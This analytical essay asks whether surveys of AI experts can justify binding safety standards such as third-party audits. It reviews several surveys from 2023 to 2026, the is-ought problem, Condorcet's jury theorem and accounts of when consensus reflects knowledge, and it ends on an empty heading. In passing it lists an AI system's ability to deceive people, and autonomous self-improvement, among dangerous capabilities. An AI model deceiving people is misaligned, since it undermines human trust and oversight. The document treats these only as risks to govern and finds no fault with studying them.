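# Whether expert opinion surveys can ground binding safety standards for AI developers

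## From an expert's opinion to a developer's obligation

Researchers have surveyed experts on which safety practices AI developers should follow. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) put 50 statements to experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 people replied. Of the respondents, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." AGI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that aim to build artificial general intelligence, which means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A third-party model audit is an assessment of a model's safety by someone outside the company that built it.

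Suppose a legislature wants to require such audits and fine any company that releases a powerful model without one. Schuett and colleagues suggest that their list could be a "helpful foundation" for people who write best practices, standards and laws for these companies. How far the 98% can justify the legislature's requirement depends on what else must be true before anyone may compel a company to act on the experts' opinion.

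### Practices, standards and binding norms

A best practice is a way of working that a field regards as the one to follow, but it has no legal force of its own. A standard is more definite, though people use the word loosely. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examines how American courts use standards in lawsuits over harm. It starts with a broad definition of a standard as an agreed way of doing something, which includes a formal specification, a company's internal rule, and the habit drivers develop of keeping to one side of a shared road.

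The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish international technical standards, define a standard more narrowly. The eighth edition of their drafting rules, the *Directives, Part 2*, describes it as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, that rests on consensus, and that a recognised body has approved. A binding norm, by contrast, is a requirement that a developer can be penalised or held liable for breaking.

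The same drafting rules separate a document's normative elements, which describe its scope or set out its provisions, from its informative elements, which give background and help readers understand or use the document. Provisions differ in strength, as shown by their verbs. A requirement uses "shall" and gives criteria from which a company may not deviate if it wants to claim conformance. A recommendation uses "should" and presents one course as particularly suitable without ruling out others. Requirements must also be objectively verifiable, so drafters may not use phrases like "sufficiently strong". Under these rules the audit statement is a recommendation, and it could not become a requirement as worded, because "powerful models" is too vague for an inspector to check.

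Even a requirement worded with "shall" is not binding unless a statute or contract refers to the standard. Until then, the only consequence for a company that ignores the requirement is that it cannot claim to conform. Hurwitz and Lu add that insurers, public purchasers and membership organisations can make a voluntary standard mandatory in practice.

Consensus also has a technical meaning here, which requires more than a high percentage of agreement. The current ISO/IEC *Directives, Part 1* (2026) define it as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no important part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition on a substantial issue. The parties must also have gone through a process that seeks to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection is sustained, and if it is, they must try in good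 faith to resolve it. The objector can appeal but has no veto. National standards bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Schuett and colleagues report a "broad consensus", and they found one in the everyday sense. But a survey can reach 98% agreement without establishing consensus in the technical sense. They did not ask respondents why they agreed or disagreed, so the survey produced no conflicting arguments to reconcile. They also chose respondents for expertise, whereas a standards committee has to consider whichever interests the standard concerns. When only the specialists agree, ISO and IEC can issue a Publicly Available Specification, which may rest on the consensus of the experts in a single working group and must not conflict with an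 existing International Standard. ISO and IEC thus accept agreement among experts as sufficient for this lesser document, but not for a full standard.

### The route into law

Schuett and colleagues describe a simple model of how a company's practice becomes a legal duty. Companies experiment with different ways of governing themselves, and best practices emerge from those experiments. Standards bodies draw on the best practices, and lawmakers write the standards into law. They conducted their survey mainly to help best practices emerge, but they note that the steps often run in parallel and that the results could inform standards and laws directly.

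In this model the experimenting comes first, and for AI much of it had yet to happen. Hurwitz and Lu observe that formal standards are usually scarce while a technology is young, because designs still compete and people understand the risks poorly. Their intuition is that standards more often gain legal importance later, once there are settled practices to write down or unsafe ones to correct. AI standards are arriving before stable engineering norms or much experience of accidents. The survey respondents, for example, endorsed outside audits, which the companies had mostly yet to try. Schuett and colleagues give these audits as their example of a statement based on a company's plans rather than its existing practice. OpenAI had announced that it would commission them, but the researchers could find no similar announcement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

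A further difficulty, which more experience would not remove, is that the four steps describe how practices become law without showing whether they should. A practice might pass through all four because it is wise, or because it is cheap for the largest companies but not for their smaller rivals.

### From "is" to "ought"

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed a general form of this problem. He complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. "Ninety-eight per cent of respondents agree that laboratories should commission audits" is a factual premise even though it contains the word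 "should", because it only reports what people think.

On a rival interpretation, Hume's point concerns how people first come to have moral ideas, which takes feeling as well as reasoning. Someone who already has those ideas may draw moral conclusions from facts about what observers approve of. This reading gives surveys more support, since they record approval. But the approval that matters for Hume is the kind a person feels from a general point of view, with self-interest set aside, and an agreement score cannot show that a respondent employed by one of the companies concerned answered from that point of view.

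Logicians have also argued over whether the gap between "is" and "ought" is real. Arthur Prior offered a well-known counterexample. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, and that conclusion contains an "ought". A review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that the counterexample shows little, because one can replace whatever follows the "ought" with anything, including that New Zealanders be pampered, and the inference stays valid. Such an inference can't support an audit rule, which has to require something specific of developers. Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* goes further and proves a precise version of the thesis that descriptive premises never entail normative conclusions.

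Russell treats the gap between "is" and "ought" as one of a family of barriers to entailment. Another is that no collection of particular statements entails a universal one. Pollsters still use samples despite that barrier, but they state and defend the assumption that their sample resembles the population. Likewise, anyone who relies on the survey can still use it, but has to say what else they are assuming.

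### The argument in full

With the assumptions written out, the case for a binding norm looks like this, where X is any safety practice:

1. Experts agree that developers should do X.
2. These experts are reliable about whether X reduces risk.
3. The reduction is worth its cost, by a standard that one may fairly apply to the people affected.
4. Someone has the authority to require X.

Therefore that someone may require developers to do X.

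The last three are bridging premises, which connect a fact about opinions to a conclusion about duties. They concern reliability, worth and authority. The reliability premise is factual. The other two contain the value judgements, in the words "worth", "fairly" and "authority", that allow the argument to cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

The conclusion is about whether a standard is justified, not whether it is legally valid. A legislature has the power to require audits, and the requirement would be law even if every expert thought it foolish. A standard can also be justified without expert agreement. If trials had shown that audits prevent a certain kind of accident, a regulator could cite the trials instead of a survey.

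The survey by Schuett and colleagues found 98% agreement on outside audits, but only as a general idea. A law would have to specify who counts as independent, how much of the model the auditor gets to see, which models need an audit and what happens when a model fails. The researchers deliberately kept their statements abstract, which they suspect raised the level of agreement, and they left open the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice. A developer would be fined under a particular audit scheme, on which no respondent gave an opinion.

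The survey offers at best indirect support for the reliability of the experts' judgements. The researchers selected people by their publications and their roles at relevant organisations, which is a fair way to find those who know the field but does not show that they can tell which practices lower risk. Participants in an accompanying workshop listed the lack of good evaluation criteria for model audits among the obstacles to best practice, and they asked what a robust auditing system would consist of. Experts can sensibly favour audits while that question is open, but they cannot yet report that audits work.

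Whether audits are worth requiring is harder still to determine. An audit costs money, may delay a release, and may expose confidential details to outsiders, and the researchers did not ask respondents how much of this they would accept. Two experts could agree exactly on how far audits reduce risk but disagree about whether the reduction justifies delaying a useful product by three months. Their expertise would not settle the disagreement, because it is partly about how much risk a company may impose on other people. When the researchers invited respondents to name practices missing from the list, one proposed that laboratories engage the public and civil society in determining what level of risk is acceptable, presumably because they did not think a panel of experts had already determined it.

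The survey provides no authority to bind developers. The respondents answered for themselves and did not represent even their own employers. A more ambitious questionnaire could describe a specific audit scheme, state its price and the delay it would cause, and ask respondents for their reasons. The results would then be evidence about reliability and, to some extent, worth, but no wording of the questions would give the respondents the power to oblige anyone.

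### Three senses of "ground"

Much of the disagreement over whether expert surveys can "ground" a norm arises because "ground" has at least three senses.

Opinions may be evidence for a norm. A structural engineer's view that a bridge needs a thicker beam is a reason to think that it does, but whether the bridge stands does not depend on what the engineer thinks. Opinions may also constitute a norm, when agreement itself makes something right. The clearest case is the drivers on the shared road, who have no correct side to drive on until they settle on one. Product compatibility standards work the same way. Opinions may also authorise a norm, as legislators' votes turn a bill into law.

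Whether a safety practice works seems to depend much more on the practice itself than on whether experts agree about it. If every expert endorsed an audit method that missed the dangerous behaviour, the method would still miss it. American courts also mostly treat standards as evidence. In the decisions that Hurwitz and Lu examined, complying with a standard almost never settled a case in the defendant's favour, and departing from one was rarely enough by itself to lose it. They predict that courts will keep the final judgement unless the law expressly tells them to defer to a standard. When a law does so, the standard gets its force from that law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a company following certain official standards meets the matching legal requirements.

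These distinctions lead to four views of what expert agreement can do. The first is that expert agreement is evidence of what developers should do, and that those who write the rules should weigh it as evidence. The second is that professional opinion helps define the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, so a developer who falls below what the profession expects is at fault for that reason. The third, held by defenders of public authority, is that only an accountable institution may decide what risks and costs to impose on people, with experts as its advisers. The fourth is that standards should rest on measured effects, and that expert opinion may substitute for measurements only while they are missing.

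## What the surveys asked and what they found

Each of these views depends on what experts have agreed to. Between 2023 and 2026, four research teams asked experts what developers should do, which measures would reduce risk, at what point a developer should stop, and who should act. These questions bear on different premises of the argument for a binding norm.

All the teams looked for people with relevant knowledge instead of sampling at random, so the percentages describe those who answered and may not hold for the whole field.

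### What developers should do

The 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues is the most direct attempt to learn which practices experts endorse. The researchers invited 92 people, and 25 of the 51 who replied worked at AGI labs. Respondents rated 50 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". Mean agreement (M) is the average rating, excluding "I don't know" answers.

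The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50. In that time, a respondent can say whether an idea sounds right but can hardly think through how a company would carry it out.

Agreement was very high. On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed, and the mean agreement across the list was 1.39. Five practices had the highest means:

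- assessing a model's risks before releasing it (M = 1.9)
- dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as manipulating people (M = 1.9)
- third-party model audits (M = 1.8)
- safety restrictions on who can use a released model and how (M = 1.8)
- red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for weaknesses before its release (M = 1.8)

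Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed with each of these practices. The same share agreed with monitoring released systems and with reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it, though the means for these two were somewhat lower, at 1.7.

The statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models ranked lowest (M = 0.4). It was the only practice without majority support, with about 42% in favour. Only 13% disagreed, while 29% neither agreed nor disagreed and 16% did not know. The statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones ranked second lowest (M = 0.6) and drew the most disagreement of any item, at 16.2%.

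Respondents were generally less supportive of giving notice before a release. Notifying a government and notifying the people a model would harm each had a mean score of 0.9. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought it infeasible to notify other labs. Respondents strongly supported reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs, with a mean score of 1.7. The difference matters for regulation because an authority that hears about a model only after an accident cannot stop its release.

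Respondents also proposed 50 further practices, including protecting whistleblowers, publicly predicting how often harmful incidents would occur, and tracking how well models can automate AI research. Almost no practice was proposed by more than one person, but two people suggested an internal review board, and two suggested a "merge-and-assist" clause, under which a company promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely and to help it instead. Since respondents could rate only the practices the researchers had thought of, a practice's absence from the top of the ranking is weak evidence that it lacks support.

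Schuett and colleagues offer the list as a foundation for standards and law. They also suggest that companies compare it with their current practices and look for gaps.

### Which measures would reduce risk

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked experts directly about effectiveness. This is a separate question from what companies should do, since someone may think that companies should commission audits without expecting the audits to achieve much. Three of the paper's six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The paper analyses answers from 76 of the 303 experts invited. About six of the 76 worked in industry, and the others came mostly from universities and non-profits. Their specialities ranged from AI safety to critical infrastructure, elections,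 weapons and discrimination.

The researchers took their categories of harm from the European Union's AI Act, which has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale. They distinguished four such risks:

- disruption of critical sectors, for example by cyberattacks on digital infrastructure
- damage to democratic processes
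- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, together with other serious dangers to public health
- harmful bias and discrimination

Respondents then rated how strongly they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of the four risks. That came to 108 ratings per person, and 29 people who began the survey did not finish it.

Three measures did best overall. Depending on the risk, 70–91% of respondents agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, 70–86% said the same of risk assessments before deployment, and 62–87% said it of third-party audits. The figures for risk assessments and audits are well below the 98% they received in 2023, but the two surveys asked different people different questions.

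The 2024 figures also depend on the assumptions that the law requires each measure, that companies carry it out well, and that a competent regulator oversees it. Uuk and colleagues gave respondents these assumptions to separate the value of the measures from any trouble in implementing them. But much of the dispute about audits concerns implementation. In written comments, experts pointed to the lack of standard evaluation methods and the difficulty of finding independent, competent auditors, problems that a well-executed audit would already have overcome. Several participants objected that effectiveness depended on significant "ifs", and the researchers accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures. The ranges are therefore best read as opinions about what a measure could achieve under good conditions.

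The researchers also asked each respondent to choose the ten measures that would work best in combination. Unlike an agreement scale, this forces people to leave something out. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits. Uuk and colleagues used these choices, along with the effectiveness ratings, to identify eight priority measures, each of which more than 40% of respondents had chosen. That threshold is low, because if everyone had picked ten of the 27 measures at random, each would have appeared on about 37% of the lists.

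Whistleblower protection was among the eight, and 66–75% of respondents judged it effective. It was missing from the 2023 ranking because that survey had not asked respondents to rate it, though one respondent had suggested it.

Respondents could also mark a measure as "not feasible" if scientific or technical understanding was too immature to implement it robustly. No more than 9% marked any one measure this way. Uuk and colleagues conclude that at least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, but some respondents who didn't choose this option may have had no view. This definition of feasibility also excludes money, staff and a regulator's capacity.

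The researchers are not entirely consistent about how their results should be used. They warn that a high percentage does not necessarily mean experts support adopting a measure, since the study did not fully consider costs or wider effects. Yet they also conclude that regulatory frameworks should mandate independent audits and robust reporting. The warning seems to be the sounder reading, because a respondent asked to assume that the law requires audits has not given an opinion on whether it should.

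### When a developer should stop

A rule that calls for extra precautions must specify when they apply. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on economic and technology policy. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, they use "threshold" to mean a predefined point above which further safeguards become necessary.

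The researchers invited 379 experts, 268 of them from the OECD's network of AI specialists, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The questionnaire contained 98 statements grouped under 13 questions, with the same scale from -2 to 2. Every question was optional, and the number of people answering fell from about 160 on the first question to about 113 on the last.

Respondents agreed most readily about the qualities a threshold should have. They agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds it (M = 1.56) and that governments should be able to enforce it (M = 1.46). They also agreed that thresholds should be justified (M = 1.42) and "future-proof" (M = 1.47), by which the researchers meant frequently updated. Some of this agreement offers little guidance on how to write a threshold, since few people would favour an unjustified one.

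Support was weaker for the statement that thresholds should be numbers, or at least numerical ranges (M = 0.62). Almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it. This weaker support is in some tension with the demand for outside verification, since numbers are usually the easiest thing for outsiders to check.

Respondents disagreed most about whether some thresholds should rely on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Their answers had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.97, the largest in the survey. The result would be almost the same if 64% of a group somewhat agreed and 36% somewhat disagreed, though other patterns could also produce it. Developers can measure training compute before a model is finished, and bigger training runs tend to produce more capable models. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger, and more efficient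 training methods can make a limit obsolete.

Respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (M = 1.20), but they moderately supported using it to pick out systems that need closer examination (M = 0.68). The AI Act already uses compute in roughly the second way, by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers set this threshold before the experts had reached agreement.

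A public consultation alongside the survey drew 45 participants and produced a similar result. Twenty-five of them called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted other kinds of thresholds to complement it.

The researchers also asked what should happen when a system crosses a threshold, which is where their survey comes closest to a binding norm. They distinguished among several kinds:

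- A red line marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. Respondents agreed that a company whose system crosses one should pause development and deployment (M = 1.27).
- A capability threshold takes safeguards into account. There was less support for pausing when a company exceeds one and cannot implement adequate safeguards (M = 0.83).
- A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm. On whether exceeding it should strictly rule out deployment, the mean was exactly 0.

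Schuett and colleagues attribute the last result mainly to the unreliability of current methods for estimating risk. Respondents had agreed that this unreliability makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate (M = 1.23). So they wanted thresholds that governments could enforce, but were undecided about the strict rule that would make a risk threshold binding.

Interviews with AI researchers show more of the reasoning behind such doubts. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked what might happen when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, and how developers and governments should respond. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed 25, including seven current and four former researchers at frontier AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most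 severe and urgent AI risks.

They disagreed, however, on whether red lines were a good response. One forecasting researcher said they were hard to specify: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to track. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but a model might exceed that score without being dangerous, or be dangerous without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better but is much harder to measure. Anyone drafting a verifiable requirement for a formal standard would face the same trade-off.

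Some participants preferred transparency measures, such as a duty to report progress in automating research. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured such measures, but in their results they count only five who clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. These participants often raised the idea unprompted, so the count may understate its support. The researchers claim no consensus and present the interviews as a way to understand why people expect a safeguard to work or backfire.

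### Who should act

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable to them, and who is responsible for addressing them. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and the concentration of power.

The researchers used a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw the others' answers and anonymous comments and could change their ratings. A total of 214 people completed all three rounds. Apart from a general question about their main concerns, experts judged only risks they said they knew about, so the number rating each risk ranged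 from 34 to 163.

To measure responsibility, the researchers asked experts to rate seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Their definition of responsibility combined three elements:

- **Obligation:** how far the actor should take the lead in addressing the risk.
- **Capability:** how far the actor has the specialised skills and resources to address it.
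- **Causal influence:** how far the actor causes or contributes to the harm.

Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. "Governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) scored similarly on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI received only 2 or 3 for most risks, although experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert argued that these people lack the power to reduce the risks, and that assigning them responsibility would misplace accountability.

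Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. By this test, experts agreed that developers of general-purpose AI are highly or primarily responsible for most risks. The test is stricter than a simple majority, but it measures only how closely the answers cluster, unlike a standards committee's test for consensus.

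The experts gave a single score for all three elements, so it is also unclear what they agreed on. An expert might rate a developer at 5 because it ought to act, because it has the best engineers, or because its model causes the harm. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate these judgements. Someone who wants to impose a legal duty needs the judgement about obligation in particular. Even a separate score for obligation would not establish what the developer must do, since it could take the lead on a risk through many different safety practices.

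The experts also rated the severity of each risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or help design weapons, the average was 21.5%. It fell to 12% assuming organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

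That fall suggests experts expect precautions to help, but it isn't evidence for any particular precaution. The researchers deliberately kept their description of these efforts brief, and they note that experts may have imagined different policies. They also described the efforts as cost-effective, which assumes that the precautions are worth their cost.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards work, which ones developers should adopt, or what they would cost. They say their findings can guide priorities and clarify whom experts expect to bear responsibility. In their discussion, they go further and call for measures such as regulation, liability and mandatory insurance. They argue that a developer that slows down to improve safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to other people. This is a serious argument for outside pressure on developers,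 but it comes mainly from economics, and one could make it without the ratings.

### How much risk to accept

Saeri and colleagues also observe that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many frameworks for governing risk. They cite guidelines on tolerable risk from two American agencies that manage dams. The panel did not say how much risk it would tolerate, so the judgment that 10% is too high relies on a standard from another field.

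Unlike the four main studies, a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, required respondents to compare the risk they expected with the risk they would accept. IST surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought that the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. But the question concerned national strategy, and people who agree that the risk is too high might still disagree about whether audits are the remedy.

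These respondents were security professionals. Evidence from inside the AI companies is more scattered. The Future of Life Institute surveys the companies, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that more than half took part in the latest round. A company's official answers are useful evidence of its practices, but they may differ from what its engineers believe.

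Employees of frontier AI companies have also signed a public statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the signatory list, shows 1,134 signatories as of 28 July 2026, 267 of them anonymous. That is far more people than any of the surveys reached. However, the list includes only people who agreed with the statement, so it cannot show what share of the workforce they represent or how many colleagues read it and declined to sign.

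Future surveys may find less agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and which methods for addressing each one are most promising. The paper predicts that asking now would produce many contradictory responses and no clear majority, but that views will converge as the risks become more apparent. The contrast with the 85.2% average agreement found in 2023 may be partly due to the question, since respondents in that survey could agree with all 50 listed practices without having to choose the most promising.

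### What the questions cover

The table compares the four main studies with the premises needed to justify a binding norm. For reliability, it shows only whether the researchers asked experts if a practice reduces risk. None of the four teams tested whether the experts' opinions were correct.

| Study | Agreement that developers should do X | Reliability: does X reduce risk? | Worth: is the reduction worth its cost? | Authority: who may require X? | Use proposed by the researchers |
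|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 50 practices (2023) | Yes, in general terms | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | A foundation for best practices, standards and regulation; a checklist for gaps in company practice |
| Uuk and colleagues, 27 measures (2024) | Not asked directly | Yes, assuming good execution | Not asked | Not asked; respondents assumed a legal requirement | Guidance for regulation and industry practice, with a warning against reading the percentages as endorsements |
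| Schuett and colleagues, thresholds (2025) | Yes, on what companies should do when they exceed a threshold | Partly, through questions about the limits of evaluations and risk estimates | Partly, through questions about how to justify thresholds | Partly, through questions about who should set thresholds | Evidence for policy discussions, with more research needed |
| Saeri and colleagues, 24 risks (2026) | No specific practice; experts rated who is responsible | Only for an unspecified set of precautions | Not asked; one scenario assumed cost-effective efforts | Not asked; responsibility for a risk does not amount to authority over others | Setting priorities among risks and clarifying who should bear responsibility |

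## The view that expert agreement is evidence of what developers should do

Most legislators cannot tell a good evaluation of dangerous capabilities from a bad one, but they can ask people who know more. If several radiologists give the same diagnosis, a patient who cannot read the scan still has a reason to accept it. On this view, agreement among AI experts gives legislators the same kind of reason to adopt a safety practice.

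Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reviews several defences of deferring to expert consensus. Anderson and Collins, for example, accept that interests and biases affect how scientific controversies turn out, but still think science is the most reliable way to the truth, so laypeople have no better alternative than to trust a scientific consensus. For this argument to hold, experts need only be right more often than whoever would decide without them. Lawmakers who ignored the experts would have to rely on their own impressions or on what developers told them, and neither seems likely to do better.

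### How opinions add up

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published a theorem that helps explain why agreement among many people might count for more than one person's opinion. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and these chances are independent, so one member's being right makes the others no more or less likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that, under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

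For an odd number of judges *n*, each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 51 independent judges, as many as took part in the 2023 survey, are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 7% of the time, because adding judges makes the majority less reliable when each is wrong more often than right. If all of them copy one source, the group is no more reliable than a single judge.

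The vote on third-party audits was about 50 votes to 1. How much stronger this evidence is than a bare majority depends almost entirely on whether the experts judged independently. If they did, and each had a 60% chance of being right whichever answer is correct, each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). A lead of 49 votes then multiplies the odds by more than 400 million. If everyone copied a single expert, the whole vote would multiply them by only 1.5.

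The lopsided result is also a reason to doubt that the simple model fits. Independent judges who were each right 60% of the time would split 50 to 1 or wider in fewer than one in a billion votes. So either the respondents were much more than 60% reliable on this question, or something they had in common made their answers more alike. We can't determine which from the percentage alone.

Schuett and colleagues collected responses anonymously, which made it harder for respondents to copy one another but did not ensure that their answers were independent. People who never see each other's votes may still have read the same papers, learned the same concepts and relied on the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls these common causes, and they tend to make people right or wrong together.

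Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which the judges' competence varies with the problem and falls below half when the shared evidence is misleading. As long as competence is high more often than it is correspondingly low, larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off below certainty. If the available evidence about audits had a one-in-five chance of being misleading, the majority of even an unlimited number of experts relying on it would be right only 80% of the time.

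In one model of group voting, each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability. Large groups remain almost certain to be right only if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the chance that a voter judging independently is right. For voters who are 60% reliable, the limit is one in six. Above that limit, a very large group almost always agrees with the leader, even when the leader is wrong. Nobody has measured how often AI safety researchers adopt a prominent colleague's opinion, but even a fairly low rate would be enough to matter.

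The theorem also requires judges to be better than chance, so experts' track record matters. Dietrich and Spiekermann offer one reason for optimism: people who discover that they are usually wrong can reverse their judgements. But they can discover this only if they find out how their judgements turned out, and experts in this field have had little chance to do so because there have been few outside audits to learn from.

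### When agreement reflects knowledge

Lawmakers can rarely estimate how competent or independent a group of experts is. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) offers conditions that are somewhat easier to check. Miller considers several competing explanations for why experts agree, and argues that their agreement supports a claim when shared knowledge is the best explanation.

Experts may agree on the right answer by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch, or they may all have been misled. For about thirty years from the 1950s, medical researchers wrongly agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller traces the persistence of this error to several unrelated influences: a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and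 drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. Experts may also agree for tactical reasons. In 1956, leading American geneticists published a joint statement on radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on the subject.

The agreement in the AI surveys is fairly unlikely to be tactical, because anonymous respondents have less reason to present a united front than people who write a public statement. Miller sets three conditions for ruling out the other explanations, and a consensus can meet each of them to varying degrees.

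One condition is "social calibration", which requires experts to mean the same thing by their terms and share basic standards of evidence. Miller's example of a failure is the agreement governments reached at a 1994 United Nations conference on population, which may have depended on phrases such as "reproductive rights" that different groups could interpret differently. AI specialists share much of their vocabulary, and most of the 2023 respondents probably had a similar idea of what red teaming involves. But Schuett and colleagues did not specify when the practices should apply, so one respondent may have been endorsing audits now and another audits as AGI approaches. Participants in their workshop named the lack of agreed definitions, including one for "AGI", as an obstacle to best practice. The field seems to meet this condition for the general idea of an audit, but not for the details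 a rule would need.

Miller also requires "apparent consilience of evidence", meaning that different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion. Epidemiologists and toxicologists study a suspected poison by different methods, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two epidemiologists. The researchers did not ask respondents why they supported AI audits, so nobody can say whether that support rests on different kinds of evidence. Respondents may have been thinking of financial audits, of tests they had run themselves, or of the same influential paper. Schuett and colleagues recommend that future surveys include people from safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power, which would help because those fields have their own evidence about what outside inspection achieves.

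The remaining condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, backed by several kinds of study. If we then learned that tobacco companies had supported all the studies, knowledge would no longer be the best explanation of the consensus, even if the studies seemed to fit together well. Miller therefore wants agreement to extend across people with different employers, financial ties and backgrounds, which guards against both expected biases and those nobody has thought of.

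In the 2023 survey, almost half the respondents worked for the companies whose conduct the survey was about. Of the 33 who allowed the researchers to publish their names, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Two worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded work on AI safety, and one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey. The named respondents may not be typical of the rest, but the researchers describe the field as relatively small and say that their choice of invitees was probably biased towards experts they already knew. They published no information about who funded the respondents' research or what the respondents had read, so outsiders cannot tell how independent the academics and non-profit staff were of the companies, or of one another.

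These ties are less damaging than the tobacco money in Miller's example. The tobacco companies wanted the conclusion their researchers reached, whereas an employee who endorses outside audits is asking for scrutiny of their employer. An established company might still welcome a rule that its smaller rivals could not afford. Majorities also supported audits in the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, which had few respondents from industry. Similar answers from two groups with different employers are better evidence than either group's answers alone, although both may have drawn on the same literature.

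Philosophers dispute whether diversity matters in itself. Miller's review describes a rival account by Jacob Stegenga, who thinks the important thing is a process that takes in all available evidence, assesses it by several criteria and limits how freely each person can interpret it. He values diversity mainly because it tends to bring in more evidence. The AI surveys do no better by this test, because rating a list of statements is not a review of evidence.

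So the agreement on audits partly meets Miller's conditions, and lawmakers should give it some weight, but much less than the 98% figure suggests. Audits may still be a good idea. Miller stresses that when a consensus fails the conditions, the claim may still be true and the experts may still have excellent reasons for believing it. Outsiders then have to examine those reasons, because the agreement adds no evidence beyond them.

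### What would give a panel authority

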